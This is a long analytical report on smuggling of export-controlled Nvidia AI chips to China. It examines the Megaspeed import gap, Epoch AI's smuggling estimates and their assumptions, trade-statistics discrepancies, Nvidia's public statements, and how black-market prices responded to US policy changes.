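Bloomberg's suspicion rests mainly on the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia catalogued, about 86,000. The gap is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. More than half of the imported chips were from the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s and estimates that the missing chips are worth about $1.7 billion and have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

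Some of the 50,000 chips may still have been in storage. US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office that summarises an earlier press report. All 50,000 would fit in an ordinary warehouse. They would fill about 6,250 eight-chip servers. With one server per 1.2-square-metre pallet and pallets stacked two high, these would take up 3,750 square metres of floor, plus aisles.

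But storing that many chips would be very expensive. B300s rented for $4.55 per chip per hour in November 2025. Even at $2 per hour, the owner of 50,000 idle chips would lose about $880 million in rent a year. A company might accept that for a few months while it waited for a power connection, but probably not for much longer.

Ownership could also explain part of the gap. Nvidia counted machines that belonged to Megaspeed. If Megaspeed imported servers and sold them to another company in Malaysia, the servers would appear in the customs data but not in Nvidia's catalogue, even if they never left the country. Nvidia may also have visited some sites before the last deliveries arrived, or missed a site.

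In late 2025 or later, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reproduces this reply, along with Megaspeed's statement that it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list several months before the reply, but a supplier can stop selling to a customer under investigation without having found any diversion.

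Nvidia also had a commercial interest in Megaspeed, whose purchases made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year, according to Senator Cotton's letter. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers.

An outside count would be more persuasive. Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would settle the question only if it matched serial numbers to import records and checked that the machines run.

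The most direct sign that hardware reached China is a Free Malaysia Today report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If the report is right, the chips almost certainly entered China in breach of US law. Megaspeed did not necessarily supply them, because Shenzhen dealers had sold B200 servers openly since 2025 and the two firms could have bought from any of those dealers.

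### The American investigation

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

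On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex. Suppliers now need a licence to provide them with anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse it by default. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes the effect less precisely as a bar on buying American semiconductors.

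Press accounts differ on what the US government has accused Megaspeed of. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) describes a firm "alleged by US authorities to have diverted advanced AI chips to China". Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's formal reason was weaker. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not assert that any diversion had taken place. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its reputation.

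The US government had announced no charges by late November 2026, after more than two years of investigation with access to Nvidia's sales records and at least one site visit. The lack of charges is weak evidence of innocence, since charges in the Supermicro case also came more than two years after the alleged scheme began. But it is a reason not to count 50,000 chips as smuggled. In its model, Epoch AI treats the true number as uncertain and possibly zero.

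### What customs data can show

Customs declarations normally record the importer, the exporter, the declared value and a description of the goods. An analyst can add up the servers that arrive in a country, mostly from factories in Taiwan, and compare the total with the data centres available to run them. Electrical power is the most useful limit for this comparison, because every server needs it and developers often publish a site's power capacity.

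The 136,000 chips attributed to Megaspeed would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. If each server drew 14 kilowatts, as a B300 server does, the servers would need about 240 megawatts before cooling. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued would need about 150 megawatts. Both estimates are somewhat high, because H100 servers draw less power. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg found the company's declared data-centre capacity too small for its imports.

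The method depends on knowing what each shipment contained. AI servers fall under the same international customs heading as ordinary computers, so national statistics on computer imports mix the two. Declarations for individual shipments are better, but some describe the goods vaguely, and an analyst may have to estimate the number of chips from the declared value. At $40,000 a chip, $4.6 billion of imports would be 115,000 chips, and at $30,000 it would be 153,000. The difference of 38,000 is three-quarters of the gap that Bloomberg found. Bloomberg's figures imply $33,800 a chip, or about $270,000 a server, which is low for imports that were more than half Blackwell. Either Megaspeed got good prices, or it declared low values, or the chip count is somewhat too high.

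Sales figures by country are much less reliable than shipment records for tracing chips. Singapore became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue in 2024, and many observers suspected smuggling. Nvidia answered that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that a billing address does not show where the chips go, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. A company with a finance office in Singapore and a data centre in Malaysia would add to Singapore's total even if none of its servers passed through Singapore. A large gap between Nvidia's Singapore revenue and the capacity of Singapore's data centres would therefore not be evidence of smuggling on its own.

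Re-exports can also inflate an import total. Bloomberg combined records from Malaysia and Indonesia, so if Megaspeed had moved 1,000 eight-chip servers from one country to the other, those 8,000 chips would be counted twice unless the analysts removed the duplicates. Servers sent back to the manufacturer for repair and later re-imported cause the same error.

Other errors in the data make diversion look smaller than it is. If a smuggler declares a server as tea, no export is recorded under the right heading, so the server seems to have stayed in Malaysia. Site counts can also be wrong. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors say a December 2025 recording captured Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a US inspection. If anyone had done the same at Megaspeed's sites, the true gap would be larger than 50,000.

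Even a perfect count would show only that the machines had left, not where they ended up. In early 2025, Singapore's police knew that a group of servers had reached Malaysia but not whether they had stayed there. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said this publicly in March and asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

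### Evidence from the receiving end

Buyers in China leave records too, especially state institutions that have to publish tenders. A policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Chinese military procurement. The military sought advanced Nvidia chips before and after the US controls began, for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. It kept buying them even as Huawei made a growing share of the processors it used.

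A tender proves that an institution wanted a product and expected someone to offer it, but on its own it does not prove delivery, and it almost never shows the route. An order for B200s or B300s is evidence of smuggling. The word "Nvidia" alone is not, because China has a large stock of Nvidia chips that it imported lawfully, including A800s and H20s.

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not determine where the chips were. They may have been outside China, since a telecoms network can extend to data centres abroad. The chips amount to four servers, worth about $10 million in total at that month's Shenzhen prices.

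Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is probably fair relative to its own sales, because Megaspeed, its largest Southeast Asian customer, accounted for less than 2% of its data-centre revenue. But Nvidia's sales are a poor measure of the smuggled chips' importance to China, whose legal supply is far smaller than Nvidia's worldwide output.

*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in September on a larger inquiry into how Chinese firms get around the controls. The scale of the Supermicro case alone makes a total in the billions plausible, but it also means that adding this total to those from court cases could count some servers twice.

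### Renting, selling to subsidiaries and smuggling

Chinese users rented many of the chips they used in Southeast Asia, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed, and such renting was mostly lawful until November 2026. The political objection is that the computing power still benefits China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, relays a New York Times report along these lines, which Alibaba called "groundless". Even if the customer is objectionable, rented chips do not belong in an estimate of smuggled volume.

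Sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary are harder to classify, because the buyer is Chinese-owned but the chips do not enter China. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop such sales, which suggested that Blackwell chips might already have reached Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026). The loophole dated from May 2025, when the department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). Some apparent diversion between those dates may therefore have been sales that the exporters considered legal.

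A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the manufacturer needs no licence. Export law applies when the chips leave the country, and by then the manufacturer may have lost track of them. This route could become more attractive under the November rule, which exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for Southeast Asia. Whether a Chinese-owned firm can use the exemption depends on how officials treat its parent company.

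The choice between renting out a server and reselling it in China depends on the premium. In July 2025, a B200 server sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000. If the owner had paid $300,000 to $400,000, the gross profit was $20,000 to $190,000. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the same server would bring in $210,000 a year, before electricity and data-centre fees. A reseller could reinvest the money several times a year and needed no power supply. But an operator with space, electricity and a reliable tenant had little reason to risk prison by reselling in China.

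By late November 2026, the comparison between renting out a server and selling it had changed considerably. A B300 server that cost $550,000 might sell for $3 million in Shenzhen, a gross profit of $2.45 million, or almost five years of full rent at that month's rates. Operators whose Chinese tenants needed a licence to stay had even more reason to consider selling. Nobody has shown that they sold servers there, and the thousands of B300s on offer outside China suggest that many looked for lawful buyers first.

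### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required one under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to export, re-export or transship high-performance American AI chips, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed a month earlier. If Megaspeed sent chips to China before the permit rule began, it could have broken US law without breaking that rule, although false customs declarations were already a serious offence in Malaysia.

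The trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported chips. It also denied having cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry called the visits routine monitoring. The distinction matters because a suspected company can cite an uneventful visit as proof that all its servers are present.

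Singapore's police can act only on breaches of local law, such as false declarations. They have charged four people and four companies in the separate server-fraud case (Singapore Police Force, *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

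Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, when the US investigation was already under way. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of US interest in the company on 24 June, when US officials inspected it. Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang and impounded her passport the same day.

To prove a false declaration, the police needed foreign records showing where the servers had ended up. Singapore asked the United States in July 2025 to help obtain information from Supermicro, and repeated the request several times starting in September. It says it has received little from either the United States or Supermicro. Epoch AI names Megaspeed's suppliers as Nvidia and Aivres, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, so the Supermicro records may concern other companies in the same inquiry.

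In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in the country since it began.

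## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

No public record shows where 50,000 of the chips that Megaspeed imported went, and most smuggling leaves even fewer records. Any total for China is therefore an estimate based on a limited number of known cases and assumptions about the rest. The most detailed estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not machines rented abroad.

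Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's own computing power was smuggled. It treats 300,000 H100e as a quarter of what China had imported lawfully or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e gives a total of 1.86 million, making the smuggled share 35%. That share would be 19% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

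Estimates of how many chips were smuggled effectively begin in 2024, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800 until late 2023 and had little reason to pay smugglers. Gregory C. Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023, and that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the analysts consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range contains nine in ten results. The 90% range depends on the analysts' judgement about the inputs, so it will be too narrow if they were overconfident.

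### Scaling up the known cases

One of Epoch AI's two methods tracks chips as they leave the legal supply chain. It starts with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations, and excludes attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
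| Singapore server-fraud case | about 15,600 | about 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | about 13,000 | about 12,700 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the total, and neither company's estimate comes from a count of chips in China. For Supermicro, Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion in the indictment into 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s. For Megaspeed, it uses the difference between the number of chips imported and the number found in Nvidia's inspection.

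The simulation discounts the alleged amounts before scaling them up. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers went to China, although prosecutors specify only $510 million. Epoch AI justifies going above the prosecutors' figure by citing a passage in the indictment alleging that most of the servers were diverted. Thailand's limited data-centre capacity also supports this. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity.

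For Megaspeed, the simulation allows anything from zero to 50,000 chips. A further discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 80% of the total. With the midpoints of these ranges, the 282,000 H100e shrink to about 153,000:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The last step is to divide by the detection rate. If it is 25%, the true total is four times the known amount.

| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 H100e | Total after the discounts |
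|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate using this method has a median of 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the figures in the right-hand column. The detection rate affects the total far more than any other input. Lowering it from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, while the discounts cut the total by almost half.

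### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% with a median of 25% in its main text, but as 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5% in a note. The simulation probably used the range in the note, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary by large multiples. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range, which is 24.5% for 10% to 60% and 28% for 10% to 80%. The difference between the ranges hardly affects the median but does affect the low end of the total, since a detection rate of 80% leaves much less undiscovered smuggling than one of 60%.

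Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI based its assumption on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody can draw a random sample of chip smugglers. A tax authority knows who its taxpayers are and can audit a random sample of them to learn how much evasion it usually misses. A fraud detection rate may also measure the share of offenders caught, while estimating the total number of smuggled chips from the number detected requires the share of chips detected. These shares can differ widely because a $2.5 billion customer attracts more attention than a student with six chips in a suitcase.

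If investigators detect 60% of the volume in schemes as large as Supermicro's but only 10% in smaller ones, the discounted allegations scale up to about 455,000 H100e, a quarter less than with a uniform 25% detection rate. The uniform rate implies that undiscovered schemes moved three times the volume of all the known ones, including Supermicro's. That would require either several more multi-billion-dollar operations or a very large number of small ones to have escaped notice.

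However, the detection rate should be lower for 2025, which had more of the smuggling volume, than for 2024. Charges in the prosecuted cases often came two or three years after the first deal, so by April 2026 investigators had had little time to find the shipments of late 2025.

Later revelations provide a rough test of the assumed rate. If three-quarters of the smuggling through 2025 was still hidden in April 2026, much of it should have surfaced since. Greg Lui's arrest in October added an alleged $300 million from 2023 and 2024. At $30,000 each, that is about 10,000 chips, equal to about 6% of the number on Epoch AI's list.

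Grunewald reports that two people who know Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, later told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. The average price is $31,250 a chip, the same as in Epoch AI's Supermicro figures. If the mix of models was also the same, the chips would supply about 420,000 H100e, more than all the cases on the April list combined.

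It is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases or how much took place in 2026. If all of it happened by the end of 2025 and it replaced the Megaspeed entry, known allegations would total about 590,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median would then imply a detection rate of around 90%, so either the claim is too high or the median is too low, and the word of two anonymous acquaintances is not enough evidence to tell which.

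Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published the number. Removing Megaspeed would lower the discounted total at a 25% detection rate by almost 30%, from 612,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

### Counting the dealers

The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. More than 70 distributors were openly advertising Nvidia products in 2024, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that August and spoke to 11 of them. Based on such reporters' counts, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and uses a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them.

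Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Many sellers mentioned dozens of chips a month, but one vendor described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI generally assumes that each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 for the months of the H20 ban in 2025, to allow for a dealer as large as Gate of the Era.

Assuming both ranges are lognormal, their medians are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips:

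75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips in 2024

Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with a visible seller. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and dividing by that share raises the total to around 143,000.

Because the range is so wide, a few very large sellers pull the average up to around 2,700 chips per dealer, above what a typical dealer sells. At that average, 75 dealers would sell about 200,000 chips. The simulation's median depends on how it treats differences between dealers, and this choice alone can change the estimate by up to 70%. If the simulation draws one sales figure and applies it to every dealer, the median is near 117,000. If it draws a separate figure for each dealer, high and low values offset each other and the median moves towards 200,000. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which dealers vary individually but share good and bad years.

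The dealer count may also include sellers who have nothing to sell. Caijing's account of the Shenzhen trade in 2026 describes dozens of brokers competing for the same machines, and a server that passes through three dealers adds to the sales of all three. Epoch AI adjusts its estimate upwards for chips that bypass dealers but describes no downward adjustment for chips counted more than once. This might be one reason the method's median of 700,000 H100e (range 230,000 to 2.3 million) is higher than the case list's.

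### How the two results become one

To combine the two methods, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random result from each and takes a weighted average. The case list gets more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than 615,000, the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. When one method produces a result of 2 million, it raises the average a lot even if the other produces 400,000.

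Averaging also narrows the range, because the two methods seldom both give unusually high results. A rough reconstruction that treats the two results as independent and gives the case list a 60% weight has a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.5 million, very close to the published numbers.

The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The methods share some evidence, because three brokers appear in both lists and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Both also estimate the same total, so if the case list is right and the dealer count is badly wrong, averaging them does not improve the estimate. Another way to combine them is to pick one method at random in each run, using the same weights, and accept its result. This gives a median of about 590,000 and a range of roughly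 190,000 to 1.9 million, which better reflects the uncertainty.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. But its simulation gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and the wider range would make that chance larger.

### Why the other estimates are weak confirmation

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged that smuggling was still fairly small but expected larger schemes. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a forecast by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considered one such scheme, in which a few front companies would pose as cloud providers. The Supermicro indictment describes an operation much like this. The forecasts were right to expect larger schemes, but they do not help estimate how many chips were smuggled afterward.

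Later estimates put numbers on it. In the table, which uses Epoch AI's comparison, 90% ranges are in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
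| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The figure usually quoted from CNAS (2025) is 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, but the high end of its range is about 45 times the low end. Part of its evidence came from online marketplaces, where server listings that mentioned stock offered about 1,200 chips each and card listings about 400. Together, these listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. At sales of 140,000 a year, that stock would last more than eight months. Dealers who can usually deliver within weeks have little reason to hold so much expensive hardware, so the listings probably overstate the stock, unless annual sales were far above 140,000.

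ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. It must date from March 2026 or later, because it discusses that month's Supermicro indictment, though Epoch AI dates it to April 2025. For 2024, Zakaria used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100. CNAS had assumed that about a third were slower A100s. On that assumption, the 140,000 chips equal 103,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total falls to about 415,000.

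For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation similar to CNAS's. News of a single indictment, in the Supermicro case, raised its median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although the number of chips that had entered China had not changed.

Epoch AI's dealer count also follows CNAS, using the same range for the number of dealers in 2024 and generally the same sales per dealer. Both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk rely on the Supermicro case and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in sales during the H20 ban. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, and Zakaria for comments on its own estimate.

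The three medians are therefore close largely because the estimates share evidence and methods. If reporters overcounted dealers in 2024, all three estimates are too high for that year. Epoch AI's case list is the part of its work that depends least on CNAS, but calculating a total from it requires the assumed detection rate.

The mix of chips explains much of the difference between the estimates. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the total computing power smuggled is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI counts 30% more chips and assumes about 19% more computing power per chip, because it thinks roughly half were B200s or B300s.

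*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites "one estimate" that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e, which counts H100 equivalents rather than individual chips. Either way, it is not a new measurement, and repeating an estimate can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

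### Evidence from official statistics

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. A smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but may declare it in China, where officials don't enforce American export controls.

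At $31,250 a chip, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would be about 100,000 chips, or about 180,000 H100e if the mix of chips matched the one Epoch AI assumes for Supermicro. The servers in the Supermicro case reportedly went through Thailand, so most of them may not be part of that gap. Adding the 106,000 H100e that remain from that case after Epoch AI's discount gives about 286,000 H100e for these two routes alone, which is near the low end of Epoch AI's range.

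Some of the gap may not be smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent. China could therefore record a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. The same trade heading also covers servers without restricted chips. But a sixfold gap in a product that smugglers are known to move through Malaysia is good evidence of a smuggling trade worth billions, and this evidence does not depend on counts of dealers.

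Estimates based on individual documents are far lower. In *Covert Compute*, a study by the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million and considers that figure almost certainly too low. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server. The Malaysian gap is about 240 times the $13.4 million total, which gives an idea of how much smuggling can be missing from shipment-level records.

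A Chinese government figure allows a rougher check. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, a government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, or 400,000 more than the 1.2 million that China imported lawfully or made itself. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000 H100e, which is less than the lawful supply. The 16-bit reading is therefore more plausible, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's range for smuggling. However, officials may not have counted every smuggled server, and the estimate of lawful supply could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

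### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that there was any smuggling to estimate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 17 May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, and that customers monitored themselves.

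American prosecutors now allege that $510 million worth of servers left for China in the few weeks before he spoke. The argument about size applies to full racks of 72 chips, but most smugglers trade in eight-chip servers that fit on a pallet. Even the large systems may have got through. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) notes that a Gigabyte machine with 72 Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

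In March 2026, after the Supermicro indictment, an Nvidia spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" because the company does not service diverted systems (Axios, *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026). Chinese buyers were still paying more than the American price.

Nvidia also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" that year. How well this fits the estimates depends on the bucket:

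| Smuggled through 2025 | Share of the world's AI computing power | Share of China's |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | about 1% | 19% |
| 660,000 H100e | about 3% | 35% |
| 1.6 million H100e | about 7% | 57% |

If smuggled chips are compared with world supply, the description is defensible at the low end of the estimates and a stretch at the high end. It is wrong across the whole range if they are compared with China's supply. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could also use about a million H100e in rented machines abroad. Including these lowers the smuggled share, so that ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is 16% of the 2.8 million available to Chinese companies.

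Huang changed his position under oath at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, agreeing that computers with Nvidia chips were "regretfully" being smuggled into China (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). He maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

Jensen Huang gave no number that could replace the outside estimates. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, lists the quantity of chips sold to Megaspeed among the facts he could not recall. Senators did not get a number from him either, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. McGuire wants investigators to work out with Nvidia and its customers how many chips went to which data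 centres. Those counts would replace several of the guesses in Epoch AI's model, though they would not show what was smuggled.

### No estimate yet for 2026

All these estimates stop at the end of 2025, and there appears to be no public estimate of how many chips smugglers moved in 2026. Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling would rise or fall. It thought the disruption of several large operations might reduce it, and did not know how much the looser American rules would increase lawful imports.

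Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s lawfully entered mainland China between December 2025 and early November 2026, a twelfth of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. Chinese companies therefore still had a strong reason to buy on the black market.

High prices make it unlikely that smugglers kept up the 2025 pace until the end of 2026. At about $25,000 per H100e, a typical black-market price in 2025, 480,000 H100e would have cost buyers $12 billion. The same quantity would cost $24 billion at April 2026 prices and $72 billion at the late-November asking price of $150,000 per H100e. Few Chinese companies can spend that much, and many of the largest avoid owning smuggled hardware. By November, deliveries had probably fallen well below the 2025 rate, or else buyers were paying much less than dealers asked. Smuggling could still have been heavy earlier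 in 2026, when a server cost a third as much.

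## How prices and volumes moved when policy changed

The black market can be compared before and after four policy changes made between 2023 and 2026. Distinguishing a shift in supply from a shift in demand requires some idea of sales as well as prices, and the only signs of sales for 2026 are indirect, such as dealers running out of stock.

### The October 2023 tightening

In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies had been buying legally. China accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the first controls, according to Fortune (2024). Nvidia said in May 2024 that its data-centre sales in China had fallen significantly since the October 2023 extension.

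Smuggling grew from very little to 169,000 chips in 2024, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The price of an H100 server fell, even though losing a lawful product should have sent buyers to smugglers and pushed prices up. TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted* puts the peak at around 3 million yuan, and later quotes were 7% to 10% lower. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a 2024 Financial Times finding that renting restricted chips cost less in China than in the United States. If demand rose while the price fell, supply must have grown faster than demand.

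Other things also held the price down. Sellers expected the H200, a better chip, and had reason to clear their H100s before it arrived. American buyers were no longer competing as hard for H100s as in 2023. Chinese companies could also buy the H20 lawfully, so smugglers who asked too much could lose customers to it. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell over a million H20s in 2024. At 0.15 H100e each, a million H20s equal 150,000 H100e, almost exactly the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered that year.

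The dates are too vague for a strict before-and-after test because the sources do not give the month of the 3-million-yuan peak, which may have come before October 2023. But vendors in Shenzhen were already asking double the usual price for A100 cards in June 2023, when there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling. The premium was therefore higher when the trade was small than when it was large.

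### The H20 ban of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In mid-July Nvidia said it would be allowed to resume sales. For those three months, Chinese companies had no lawful way to import a competitive Nvidia chip.

The Financial Times counted at least $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in the same period, based on sales contracts, company filings and accounts from several people with direct knowledge of the deals (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). The sellers were distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces. The count is a minimum because it covers only sales that the reporters could trace. Reuters could not verify it.

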